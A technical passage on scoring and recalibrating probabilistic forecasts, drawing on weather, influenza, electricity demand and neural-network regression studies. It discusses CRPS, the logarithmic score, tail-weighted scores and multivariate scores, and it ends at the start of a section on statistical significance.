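Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Lenkoski (2019), in *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories*, used hourly temperature forecasts for 150 places in the UK and Ireland. The baseline was the UK Met Office's 12-member ensemble, which ran four times a day and reached 36 hours ahead. They corrected it using EMOS with a normal distribution, choosing the coefficients for each place, run and lead time that minimized the CRPS over the previous 40 days. The test period ran from January 2015 to June 2016 and contained about 11.3 million pairs of forecasts and observations.

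They scored the whole distribution with the CRPS and the forecast mean with its root mean square error (RMSE). Both are in degrees:

| Hours ahead | CRPS, ensemble | CRPS, EMOS | Change | RMSE, ensemble | RMSE, EMOS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.718 | 0.555 | −23% | 1.205 | 1.054 | −13% |
| 13–24 | 0.741 | 0.596 | −20% | 1.254 | 1.131 | −10% |
| 25–36 | 0.792 | 0.636 | −20% | 1.343 | 1.204 | −10% |

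The margin of error on each score is below 0.002. Schuhen and colleagues report gains of around 20% for the probabilistic forecast and around 10% for its mean.

EMOS lowered CRPS by a larger percentage than it lowered RMSE, so the ratio of CRPS to RMSE fell from about 0.59 to 0.53. If EMOS had only shrunk the errors, with the spread shrinking in proportion, both measures would have fallen by the same percentage. Roughly half of the improvement in CRPS therefore came from a better mean and half from the rest of the distribution, mainly its spread.

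A small part of the second half is unrelated to calibration. Twelve members drawn from the true distribution have an expected CRPS 1/12, or about 8%, higher than that of the distribution itself, because their CDF rises in coarse steps. The penalty is smaller for an ensemble that is too narrow, as weather ensembles usually are, but replacing the steps with any smooth curve would have removed some of it.

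EMOS produces a normal distribution here, so the mean and variance describe the corrected forecast completely. Comparing both would have shown most of what EMOS changed, as long as the analyst also compared the variances with the actual errors. Comparing the mean alone would have shown only half the benefit. Neither comparison would have shown the remaining error. The PIT histograms after EMOS were fairly flat, but too many temperatures fell in the lower tail at every lead time.

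### Four weather variables at thousands of stations

In *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts*, Richardson reports a much larger test of EMOS at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The baseline combined the 50 ensemble members with a control run and a single high-resolution run. The forecasts dated from 2002 to early 2014, and the observations came from about 4,000 stations for temperature and wind and 3,000 for rain and cloud.

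The study used only the CRPS and converted each improvement into a gain in lead time to make it easier to interpret. For example, the corrected temperature forecast for six days ahead scored about as well as the original forecast for four days ahead, a gain of two days.

| Variable | Curve fitted by EMOS | Training record | Gain in lead time, Europe | Stations where CRPS got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
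| Temperature | Normal | 2 years | About 2 days | 4 of over 4,000 |
| Wind speed | Normal for the square root of the speed, cut off at zero | 1 year | More than 2 days | None |
| Cloud cover | Continuous curve plus lumps at clear and overcast | 5 years | About 2 days | A few |
| 24-hour rainfall | Extreme-value curve with a lump at zero | 5 years | 1 day or more | None |

According to Richardson, improvements to ECMWF's models and data usually add about one day of lead time per decade. By that standard, the correction adds as much lead time as 10 to 20 years of model development. Correction and model development also seem to address different errors, since the percentage gain from correcting five-day temperature forecasts stayed about the same between 2004 and 2014, even though the models improved considerably.

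The gains were less uniform than the averages suggest. Beyond day 5, the correction made no significant difference to temperature forecasts at a growing number of stations. For rainfall, this happened mostly in North Africa, the Arabian Peninsula and central Asia. For wind speed, the typical gain stayed at 10–15%, but the largest gains fell from as much as 60% in 2008–2010 to about 35%. The correction failed in a few cases for cloud cover, probably because of numerical problems in fitting the curve.

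The study reports no error for the forecast mean, so the division made for the UK cannot be repeated. A comparison of means and variances would have been least informative for rain and cloud, where EMOS also changes the probability of a completely dry day or a clear sky. The CRPS includes that change, but it is the most favorable measure of the correction because EMOS minimized it during fitting.

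### The entropy identity

The influenza study by Rumack and colleagues used the logarithmic score, for which the value of a perfect recalibration follows from the PIT histogram alone. Let case i have forecast density fᵢ, forecast CDF Fᵢ and true density hᵢ, and let r be the density of the PIT values pooled over all cases. The recalibrated density is r(Fᵢ(y)) · fᵢ(y), so the gain in logarithmic score for an outcome y is

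log[r(Fᵢ(y)) · fᵢ(y)] − log fᵢ(y) = log r(Fᵢ(y)).

The baseline density cancels. To get the expected gain in case i, average this over the true distribution and substitute p = Fᵢ(y):

∫ log r(Fᵢ(y)) hᵢ(y) dy = ∫₀¹ log r(p) × hᵢ(Fᵢ⁻¹(p)) / fᵢ(Fᵢ⁻¹(p)) dp.

The ratio h/f at the forecast's p-quantile is the PIT density for that case, and its average over all cases is r(p). Averaging over the cases therefore gives

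expected gain = ∫₀¹ r(p) log r(p) dp = −H(r),

where H(r) is the *entropy* of the PIT distribution, a measure of how evenly it is spread. The entropy of a density on [0, 1] is zero if the density is flat and negative otherwise, so a perfect map never lowers the expected score.

A forecaster who states a variance of 2 when the true variance is 1 has a PIT entropy of −0.097. Recalibration would gain 0.097 nats, raising the density at the outcome by about 10% on a geometric average. For the courier, the identity gives the same 0.42 nats as before.

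The CRPS has no such identity, because it also depends on how wide the forecasts are. The identity assumes that future PIT values will have the same distribution as past ones, which was nearly true for some targets in the influenza data but not for others.

### Influenza forecasts

The baseline was 27 models from the FluSight Network, a group of teams that forecast influenza in the United States. The models included simulations of how the disease spreads, purely statistical models and simple reference forecasts. Each had forecasts for nine seasons, from 2010–11 to 2018–19, in ten regions and the whole country.

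Four of the seven targets were short-term, namely the percentage of doctor's visits for influenza-like illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead. The other three were the week the season starts, the week it peaks and the height of the peak. The correction was the weighted average of a smoothed empirical map, a beta map and no correction, fitted to other seasons at a similar time of year. Rumack and colleagues measured accuracy with the logarithmic score and calibration with the PIT entropy.

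For the short-term targets, recalibration improved the score of nearly every model. On average, it improved the score about as much as shortening the forecast horizon by one week. Across models and targets, the gain in score plotted against the gain in entropy followed a line with a slope of about 1, as expected from the identity. The entropy rose almost to zero for all but two models, which were very similar to each other and scored worse than a uniform distribution.

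The correction needed fairly little data. Each past season supplied seven weeks of PIT values from 11 places. The beta map needed two seasons (about 150 values) before it helped on average, and the smoothed empirical map needed four (about 300).

Recalibration also improved the network's combined forecast, a weighted average of the 27 models, by the equivalent of about two days of lead time. Combining the models first and recalibrating afterwards worked better than the reverse, because an average of calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated.

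The results for the three seasonal targets were weaker. The average score over all models improved, but about a quarter of the models got worse. Rumack and colleagues trace this to forecasts made after the event. Once the peak has passed, a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct week, and the PIT value is about 0.5. A cluster of such values looks like underconfidence. Because the peak comes at different times in different years and places, a recalibration map fitted to the same calendar weeks mixes seasons that have peaked with seasons that have not, and it then narrows forecasts made before the peak.

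The damage can be large. Suppose half the past PIT values lie in the middle tenth of the scale because their seasons were over, while the other half are evenly spread. The PIT density is then 5.5 in the middle tenth and 0.5 elsewhere, and the identity predicts a gain of

0.1 × 5.5 × log 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × log 0.5 = 0.63 nats.

For a calibrated forecast made before the peak, however, the PIT value is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the expected change is

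0.1 × log 5.5 + 0.9 × log 0.5 = −0.45 nats.

If that forecast was a normal curve, the map leaves its mean unchanged and halves its variance. A comparison by mean and variance would make this look like an improvement, because the forecast is much sharper.

Part of the problem is that the forecasts were issued as probabilities for whole weeks or for steps of 0.1 percentage points. When one week has a probability near 1, its share of the CDF covers almost the entire range from 0 to 1, and a PIT value of 0.5 is only the midpoint of that share. Drawing the PIT value at random from that share would have spread the values evenly and removed the false sign of underconfidence. Forecasts from finished seasons would still have been a poor guide to the errors of unfinished ones.

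The study shows how much more probability the corrected forecasts gave to the eventual outcome. It does not report the CRPS, so it does not show how far the forecasts moved in weeks or percentage points.

### Neural networks on 57 data sets

In their large-scale study, Dheur and Ben Taieb compared recalibration with its main competitors on 57 tabular data sets, on subjects such as house prices, bike rentals and flight delays. Each data set had between 135 and 50,000 training cases. Two of the three baselines were networks that predict a mixture of three normal distributions, one trained on the logarithmic score and the other on the CRPS. The third baseline predicted 64 quantiles.

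They tested three kinds of correction:

- Recalibration, with the map drawn as steps, as straight lines between the points, or as a smooth curve.
- *Conformal prediction*, a family of methods that use past errors to construct intervals with guaranteed coverage. The version here, used on the third baseline, shifts every forecast of a given quantile by the same amount, chosen so that the right share of past outcomes would have fallen below it.
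- Penalties during training, which add a measure of miscalibration to the quantity that the network minimizes.

The study used four measures. It calculated calibration error as the Wasserstein distance between the PIT values and the uniform distribution, and sharpness as the average standard deviation of the forecasts. The other two measures were the CRPS and the negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

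For the network trained on the logarithmic score, the results were roughly as follows:

| Correction | Calibration error | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration, steps | Much better | Worse than with penalties | Infinitely bad |
| Recalibration, straight lines | Much better | Worse than with penalties | Much worse |
| Recalibration, smooth curve | Much better | Worse than with penalties | Slightly worse |
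| Penalty during training | Better | Little changed | Little changed |

The first two rows have very different values in the last column, although the forecasts are nearly identical. With 1,000 past cases, the step map and the straight-line map never differ by more than about 0.001. The forecasts' means, variances and CRPS would also be almost the same. But the step map gives zero density where the outcome nearly always lands, and the straight-line map gives a density that jumps up and down.

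The results differed with the other baselines. With the quantile network, conformal prediction beat the penalties on calibration error and CRPS, although its forecasts were less sharp. With the mixture trained on the CRPS, the smooth map had a clearly worse CRPS than the other two maps, and penalties based on the calibration error produced less sharp forecasts than recalibration did. Someone who tested only one baseline could easily have reached the wrong general conclusion about sharpness.

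The CRPS comparison was also not quite even. Dheur and Ben Taieb chose the strength of each penalty to minimize the calibration error, but ruled out any strength that raised the CRPS by more than 10% on a separate set of cases. They set no such limit for recalibration. Adding the penalties to a recalibrated network did not improve its calibration and tended to worsen the other measures.

Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute recalibration's advantage in calibration to a guarantee it shares with conformal prediction. Suppose there are 99 past cases, and the new case comes from the same source. Its PIT value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has exactly a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest past value. Using that past value to set the new 90% quantile gives the right coverage however bad the network is, but only on average over all cases. They prove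 that recalibration with a slightly altered step map (dividing by 100 instead of 99) is the same procedure as one form of conformal prediction.

Recalibration also requires cases that the network has not seen. When the researchers fitted the map to the training data instead, the network could learn from 80% of the data rather than 65%. The forecasts became sharper, so an analyst who looked only at their width would have preferred this version. Their CRPS and logarithmic score were slightly but not significantly better, and their calibration was significantly worse.

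Means and variances were not enough to describe these forecasts. A network that predicted a single normal distribution, which is defined by its mean and variance, did markedly worse on the CRPS and the logarithmic score than one that predicted a mixture of three normal distributions.

The study reports standardized effects, which divide the difference between two methods by the variation between five repeated runs. This makes results comparable across data sets with different units, but a tiny change in the CRPS can produce a large effect if the five runs were very similar. The study is therefore better evidence of which measures move in opposite directions than of how much a user would gain or lose.

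### Recalibrating while the network learns

In *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) recalibrate the forecast during training, whereas ordinary recalibration happens only afterwards. At every training step, they compute the PIT values of the current batch, fit a smooth map to them, and adjust the network to improve the logarithmic score of the recalibrated forecast. After training, they fit a final map to separate data to obtain the coverage guarantee.

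The quantity that the network minimizes splits in the same way as in the influenza study:

negative log-likelihood after recalibration = negative log-likelihood before + entropy of the PIT values.

Lowering the entropy makes the PIT values less even, so the method rewards the network for being miscalibrated in ways that the map can repair. In the examples that Dheur and Ben Taieb plot, the network's own forecasts had a worse logarithmic score than an ordinary network's, but the recalibrated forecasts had a better one. Penalties for miscalibration push the entropy up instead.

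The main comparison used 44 of the 57 data sets. The baseline network was also trained on the calibration cases, so that every method had the same amount of information. The new method, which recalibrates during training, had a significantly better logarithmic score than the baseline, ordinary recalibration, and recalibration combined with a training penalty. But CRPS did not differ significantly between any of the methods, and the three recalibrated versions had about the same calibration error. All three had smaller standard deviations than the baseline, so comparing variances would not have shown the new method's advantage over the other two either.

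The gain in logarithmic score was largest when the network predicted a single normal curve, which gave the baseline the least freedom to fit the shape itself. With a mixture of ten curves, the new method still beat ordinary recalibration, but its advantage over the baseline was no longer significant. Training took up to about twice as long per pass through the data.

The two scores can disagree when a few values account for many of the outcomes. In the 13 data sets left out of the main comparison, more than half the outcomes are among the ten most common values. Wine quality, for example, takes only seven distinct values. A forecaster can raise the logarithmic score on such data by placing narrow spikes of probability on the common values. Suppose a forecast puts half its probability within 0.001 of grade 6, and that half is then squeezed to within 0.0001. The density at 6 becomes ten times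 as high, which adds 2.3 nats to the logarithmic score whenever the wine gets a 6, but the CRPS changes by less than 0.001. On these data sets, the new method tended to improve the logarithmic score and worsen the CRPS.

Leaving out these 13 data sets did not remove the problem entirely, because rounded values are common in many of the others. Some of the remaining gain may therefore come from spikes too, and that part is of little use to someone who needs to know roughly how large the outcome will be.

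The follow-up used a better smooth map, which reflects back at 0 and 1 the probability that would otherwise fall outside that range. With this map, ordinary recalibration never noticeably worsened the logarithmic score when the baseline had no access to the calibration cases. The worsening found in the earlier study therefore seems to have come largely from how its map was constructed.

### AI and physics-based weather models

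The last group of studies recalibrates forecasts to compare the models behind them. AI weather models usually learn by minimizing squared error, and researchers have often ranked them by RMSE. Physics-based models do not minimize any particular measure, so critics have objected that the ranking favours AI.

In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) give every model the same correction before scoring it. They apply IDR to each model's single-valued forecasts and the outcomes to turn each forecast into a distribution, then average the CRPS of these distributions. They call this average the *potential CRPS*. It is the score of the ideally recalibrated forecasts and equals the uncertainty minus the discrimination in the three-part split of the CRPS.

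Because IDR uses only the order of the forecasts, any strictly increasing change to a model's output, such as adding two degrees to every forecast or doubling them all, leaves the potential CRPS unchanged. The score is zero only if the outcome never falls as the forecast rises and equal forecasts always have equal outcomes. At worst, it equals the score of a constant forecast.

A simulation shows what this removes. The computer draws a weather state W evenly between 0 and 10, and then an outcome from a skewed distribution (a gamma distribution) that moves upward and widens as W rises. Four forecasters all know W exactly, but each reports a different number. With 10,000 cases, the scores were:

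| Number reported | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Loss for the 90% quantile | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean of the outcome | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median of the outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile of the outcome | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

The first three measures each have a different winner, the forecaster who reported the number that scores best on that measure. An analyst who treated every forecast as a mean and compared only the errors would have ranked the last forecaster far behind the others. Yet all four forecasters have the same information, and anyone with a record of their forecasts could convert each forecaster's numbers into the same probabilities.

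The absolute error of a single-valued forecast is also its CRPS, so the table shows directly how much of each error is miscalibration. Miscalibration accounts for 6.27 of the last forecaster's 9.79 and 1.48 of the third forecaster's 5.00, which leaves 3.52 for both.

Gneiting and colleagues then applied the measure to forecasts of air pressure, temperature and wind speed near the surface in 2020. They compared two AI models published in 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The comparison covered two forecasts a day at 29,040 grid points, with lead times from one to ten days. All three models started from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, and the outcomes came from the same series of estimates.

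GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for every variable and lead time, so its lead is not due only to training on squared error. Pangu-Weather generally beat the physics-based model on pressure and wind but lost to it on temperature. The temperature scores ranged from about 0.2 °C one day ahead to just under 1 °C ten days ahead. In an older benchmark of forecasts for 2017 and 2018, physics-based models were well ahead on both RMSE and potential CRPS. The recalibrated comparison therefore does more to address the objection that RMSE favors models trained on squared error than to change the RMSE rankings.

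The temperature results were less stable when the AI models started from ERA5, a different reconstruction of the weather. The ranking of the models then depended on whether ERA5 or ECMWF's own estimates were used as the truth, and at very many grid points the differences involving the physics-based model were not statistically significant.

The potential CRPS might misrepresent what a forecaster can achieve in practice for two reasons. IDR fits the outcomes that it will be scored on, which makes the score too good. But it also uses only one number from each model run and so lacks a real ensemble's information about how uncertain the day is, which makes the score too poor. In the ECMWF data, the two effects nearly cancelled. The potential CRPS of the high-resolution model closely matched the actual CRPS of the full ensemble across grid points. It was slightly too low one day ahead and too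 high at seven and ten days, when information about uncertainty matters more.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, found that weighting the score towards extremes left the ranking largely unchanged. For Pangu-Weather and the physics-based model, they also fitted IDR to data from 2018 and 2019 and scored it on 2020, which removes the advantage of scoring it on the outcomes it was fitted to. The order of the two models again mostly stayed the same.

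A model whose temperatures are always five degrees too high can have an excellent potential CRPS, but anyone who uses its output without correction will still be wrong by five degrees. Some of that potential does seem achievable in practice. Biegert (2026) applied a range of established corrections to the output of AI and physics-based models, and the resulting probabilistic forecasts beat ECMWF's ensemble up to a week ahead for some variables. The results varied with the variable, lead time, model and correction.

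## What do these measures miss in the tails and across several quantities?

A measure can use the whole distribution and still give rare events almost no weight. Replacing 1% of a standard normal forecast with a normal ten times as wide, as in the earlier example, makes an outcome above +3 four times as likely, but the Cramér distance between the two forecasts is about 0.0002. If the mixture is the true distribution, its expected CRPS is 0.633, so correcting the tail improves the score by about 0.03%.

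At every point, the gap between the two CDFs is 1% of the gap between the CDFs of the narrow and wide normals, so the squared gap is only 0.01% of the squared gap between those normals.

Writing the CRPS as an average of quantile losses shows the same weakness. For a correct standard normal forecast, the expected loss is 0.80 at the median and 0.05 at the 99% quantile. The levels below 5% and above 95% account for 2% of the expected CRPS, and those below 1% and above 99% account for 0.1%.

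In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) forecast French national electricity demand a day ahead with a regression model that gives a normal distribution. They then kept the centre of each forecast and re-estimated its width from the weather, holidays and time of year. The average CRPS fell only from 285 to 281 MW, just over 1%, but the quantile loss fell by 14% at the 1% level and 11% at the 99% level.

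Both versions looked well calibrated, so a calibration plot would not have drawn attention to the gain either. Using three weather forecasts instead of one, and widening the demand forecast when they disagreed, brought larger gains. The losses at the two extreme levels were 21% and 17% lower than those of the original model with a single weather forecast.

### Why scoring only the extreme cases rewards exaggeration

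It is tempting to solve the problem by scoring only the cases in which something extreme happened. In the delivery example, about 5% of parcels arrive more than two days after mᵢ. Suppose an alarmist treats every parcel as one of these and always issues the distribution of arrival times found among them. The average CRPS, in days, is then:

| Parcels scored | True distribution | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
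| Only those more than two days late | 2.55 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.50 | 2.55 |

On the very late parcels, the alarmist scores five times better. The false alarms on the other 95% don't affect this score, because it leaves those parcels out.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) gave the problem its name. *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events* (Lerch, 2016) adds that the practice is bound to discredit skilful forecasters when the outcome is hard to predict. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that even a calibrated forecast will seem to have underestimated the selected events.

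This matters for a current dispute about whether AI weather models can go beyond their training data. An earlier study found that three AI models underestimated record-breaking weather, and by more when the record was broken by a larger margin. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ideal forecast of the mean would produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not prove that the models are limited to their training data.

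Biegert and colleagues describe a parallel test on the record-breaking events of 2022. Scoring only the observed records favoured ECMWF's physics-based model. When all cases were scored after recalibrating every model, the physics-based model was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. It had forecast records more often than the AI models, so its errors were mostly false alarms, while theirs were mostly misses.

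### The threshold-weighted CRPS

A better way to emphasize extremes is to keep every case and restrict the range of values over which the CRPS adds up squared gaps. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* for values above t is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Raising every simulated value and the outcome to t if they are below it, and then computing the ordinary CRPS, gives the same number.

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the score with a normal temperature forecast with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, where the record is 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the score above the record is 1.45, almost the same as the full CRPS. If it reaches only 38 °C, the score above the record is 0.60, while the full CRPS is 2.44. The 0.60 is the penalty for giving an 84% chance to a new record that did not occur, and it would be the same for any observed temperature up to 40 °C.

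The threshold-weighted CRPS is proper if the analyst fixes the threshold without looking at the outcomes. With a threshold of two days late, the true delivery forecast scores 0.05 over all parcels and the alarmist forecast scores 0.50. The score is not strictly proper, because it does not measure the part of the forecast below the threshold, so Van Velthoven and colleagues also report the ordinary CRPS.

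Emphasizing the tail does not always make an improvement look larger. For the courier's two forecasts, the expected scores are:

| Score | Baseline | Recalibrated | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.526 | 0.500 | 5% |
| CRPS above two days late | 0.0493 | 0.0485 | 1.4% |
| Quantile loss at the 99% level | 0.118 | 0.092 | 22% |

Recalibration more than doubles the probability of a delay of over two days. But even a forecaster who knows the correct probability is 5% cannot tell which parcels will be that late, and this unavoidable uncertainty makes up nearly all of the threshold-weighted score. The quantile loss changes more because the 99% quantile moves from 2.33 to 3.61 days late. A percentage improvement "in the tail" is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst says which score was used.

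Van Velthoven and colleagues used the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead. They set the thresholds at the local records for each calendar month from 1979 to 2021, then made them more extreme in steps. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also takes its thresholds from past data to avoid selecting cases by their outcomes.

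The score falls as the threshold rises because it covers less of the range, so Van Velthoven and colleagues report each AI model's score relative to the physics-based ensemble. When they used the ERA5 reanalysis as the truth, the AI ensembles were better for heat and cold records at almost every lead time and threshold. For heat, their advantage grew as the threshold rose, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank at higher thresholds and longer lead times. Some of the gains came mainly from cases in which no record was broken.

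Biegert and colleagues combined this threshold weighting with the potential CRPS and found that the ranking of the models was largely unchanged. For monthly records, GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based model on every variable and at every lead time. When they fitted the correction to earlier years, the gap between potential and actual scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds, where there are fewer past cases to fit it to.

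### Training a forecast to be calibrated in the tail

A flat PIT histogram does not guarantee reliable forecasts of extremes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, call a forecaster *tail calibrated* at a threshold t if two conditions hold:

1. The average forecast probability of exceeding t equals the frequency with which outcomes exceed it.
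2. Among the outcomes above t, the PIT values calculated from the part of each forecast above t are uniform.

They tested three kinds of correction on three-day-ahead wind speed forecasts at 124 British weather stations: EMOS, a neural network that outputs a truncated normal curve, and a network that generates samples. About 2.5% of the training observations exceeded the threshold of 12.5 m/s. When trained on the CRPS alone, all three were reasonably well calibrated overall but not in the tail.

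They also trained the neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and similar PIT distributions. But some were well calibrated in the tail and others were severely miscalibrated, so choosing among them by CRPS would have left tail calibration more or less to chance.

Wessel and colleagues then added either a penalty for tail miscalibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS to the quantity that training minimizes. The table gives the changes on new data, at one setting of the strength:

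| | Tail miscalibration, with penalty | CRPS, with penalty | Tail miscalibration, with weighted CRPS | CRPS, with weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | −65% | +4.77% | −45% | +0.09% |
| Neural network | −2% | +0.12% | −49% | +0.11% |
| Sample generator | −57% | +0.98% | −49% | +0.15% |

For EMOS, the penalty almost tripled the overall miscalibration, though from a low level, and made the threshold-weighted CRPS about 1% worse. The weighted score looks like the safer choice here because it roughly halved tail miscalibration in all three cases and barely worsened the CRPS. A truncated normal has only two parameters, so improving the fit in the tail has to make the fit in the middle somewhat worse.

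### How the logarithmic score treats the tails

The logarithmic score is far more sensitive to missed tails. In the example with the 1% mixture, the correct forecast scores better than the standard normal by 0.43 nats on average, about as much as recalibration gains in the delivery example. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the 1% of outcomes that belong to the wide component.

Suppose the outcome is 6. The log density is −18.9 under the standard normal and −8.0 under the mixture, a difference of almost 11 nats. The CRPS is nearly the same for both, 5.44 for the normal and 5.40 for the mixture, because it depends mainly on how far the forecast probability lies from the outcome, and both forecasts put most of their probability about six units away.

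This makes the logarithmic score a good check on a forecaster who ignores rare disasters, but a single outcome where the forecast density was zero makes the average score infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts are. Smoothing an ensemble to get the density used in the score also adds a tail that wasn't in the original forecast.

The *censored likelihood score*, a weighted version that Wessel and colleagues describe, uses the forecast density only for outcomes above a threshold. For an outcome below the threshold, it uses the total probability the forecast gave to that region. The score still becomes infinitely bad if an extreme outcome occurs where the forecast density is zero.

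### How separate corrections break the link between two forecasts

A customer orders the same spare part by two routes and has a problem only if both parcels are more than a day late. Bad weather delays both routes, so the errors in the predicted arrival times have a correlation of 0.8. Each error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 day. The courier's baseline forecast has the correct correlation but uses a standard deviation of 1.25 days for each parcel.

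The courier now fits a correct normal curve to each route separately and simulates the two arrivals independently. Lower scores in the table are better, and the last two columns are explained below.

| Forecast | CRPS, each parcel | Chance that both are over a day late | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.564 | 9.8% | 0.843 | 0.145 |
| Baseline | 0.572 | 13.8% | 0.855 | 0.161 |
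| Corrected separately | 0.564 | 2.5% | 0.868 | 0.534 |

Both single-parcel scores improve as far as they can, but the forecast now understates the customer's risk by a factor of four and is further from the truth than the baseline was.

Correcting each variable separately can preserve the link between variables. If the courier applies an increasing function to each route's simulated arrival times, the simulation with the latest arrival on a route still has the latest arrival afterwards, so the link remains. The link is lost if the courier replaces each route's ensemble with a probability curve, as EMOS does, and draws new values for each route independently.

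### The energy score and the variogram score

For the two parcels, the *energy score*, the extension of the CRPS to several quantities, is

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where each pair of arrival times is a point in the plane and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance.

The energy score is strictly proper, so it ranks the separately corrected forecast last, as it should, but that forecast scores only 3% worse than the true distribution. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that several researchers have criticized the score for this insensitivity. In a two-variable example that Ziel and Berk recomputed, the true correlation is −0.8 and the forecast correlation is +0.3, yet the energy score is only 5% worse.

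Ziel and Berk nevertheless defend the energy score, arguing that a small percentage difference can still be clearly distinguished from chance and that, by this standard, the score does about as well as its competitors. They also propose scoring the dependence separately from the individual variables and multiplying the two results. In their simulations, this combined score distinguished correct from incorrect dependence very well.

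The *variogram score* looks only at differences between pairs of variables. For each pair it takes

(|y₁ − y₂|ᵖ − E|X₁ − X₂|ᵖ)²

and adds up the results, with weights if some pairs matter more. The table uses p = 1. Two linked parcels arrive about half a day apart, relative to their forecast means, and the separately corrected forecast expects more than a day. Its variogram score is therefore almost four times that of the true distribution. As Pic and colleagues point out, the score cannot detect a bias that is the same for every variable. If the courier forecast both parcels five days too early, the variogram score would not change.

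Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often each score detects a given error. They made every error just large enough for the logarithmic score to detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes, and allowed false alarms 5% of the time. These are some of the detection rates, averaged over different numbers of variables:

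| Error in the forecast | Average CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean too high | 77% | 83% | 10% |
| Positive correlations missing | 8% | 25% | 24% |
| Too little skewness | 26% | 9% | 8% |
| One cluster of outcomes missing | 9% | 10% | 8% |

With 30 outcomes, the energy score usually misses small errors in the correlation. This is compatible with Ziel and Berk's results, because they used 512 outcomes, two variables and often large errors in the correlation.

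Marcotte and colleagues also simulated an operator of solar plants who has to choose which plants to run and how much power to promise. Removing all correlations from the forecast cut profit by 2.3%. The energy and variogram scores always detected this error, while the CRPS detected it 5% of the time, no more often than by chance. Adding a constant to every forecast cut profit by 5.1%. The CRPS always detected this error, while the energy score detected it 19% of the time and the variogram score 5%.

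### Restoring the link by reordering

Weather forecasters usually repair the dependence after correcting each variable. They rely on the *copula*, the part of a joint distribution that describes how the variables' ranks go together, whatever the individual distributions are. The steps are:

1. Choose a template, which is a set of cases that shows how the variables rank together.
2. Correct each variable separately, for example with EMOS.
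3. Take as many values from each corrected distribution as the template has cases, usually at evenly spaced quantiles.
4. Reorder the values so that their ranks match the template.

If the third case in the template has the latest arrival on both routes, the third corrected case receives the latest value on both. Reordering doesn't change the set of values for each route, so the single-variable scores stay the same.

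The methods differ in where they get the template. *Ensemble copula coupling* takes it from the original ensemble, so any errors in that ensemble's dependence remain. The *Schaake shuffle* uses past observations, and its refinement, *Sim Schaake*, selects past days with similar forecasts. *COBASE* (Flos, François and colleagues, 2025) fits a standard copula to the previous 30 days and draws the template from it.

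They tested these methods on temperature at three groups of three Austrian stations, and on temperature and dew point at six Dutch stations. The table shows the group in a single Austrian valley and the Dutch group:

| | Energy score, valley | Variogram score, valley | Energy score, Netherlands | Variogram score, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 7.65 | 239.6 | 3.13 | 354.9 |
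| Random draws from a fitted normal copula | 2.62 | 50.2 | 2.71 | 303.4 |
| COBASE with the same copula | 2.53 | 48.4 | 2.69 | 299.2 |
| Sim Schaake | 2.53 | 47.8 | 2.69 | 299.2 |
| Ensemble copula coupling | 2.66 | 53.3 | 2.70 | 298.8 |

COBASE beat random draws from the same copula in every group and roughly matched Sim Schaake, which had about four years of data to choose from, including dates after the forecast. Much of COBASE's advantage over random draws probably has little to do with dependence. When Flos and colleagues gave Sim Schaake randomly drawn values instead of evenly spaced quantiles, its energy score in the valley worsened from 2.53 to 2.62 with the same template. Every corrected forecast in the table has some dependence restored, so the test does not show how much worse forecasts without any dependence would have been.

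### Choosing scores for the events that matter

Pic and colleagues recommend using several scores, each evaluating a feature that a user can interpret. One way is to reduce the joint forecast to the quantity that matters and apply an ordinary proper score to it. For the customer with two parcels, that quantity is whether both are more than a day late. The expected Brier score for that event is 0.088 for the true distribution, 0.090 for the baseline and 0.093 for the separately corrected forecast, so this score detects damage that the single-parcel scores miss.

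A comparison of a baseline and a recalibrated forecast should therefore report an overall score, such as the CRPS, and scores for the thresholds, quantiles or joint events that users' decisions depend on. The analyst has to choose these before seeing the outcomes, because choosing them afterwards would bring back the problem of hand-picked cases.

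## How can a real improvement be told from chance?

Once the analyst has chosen the scores, a sound comparison takes four steps.

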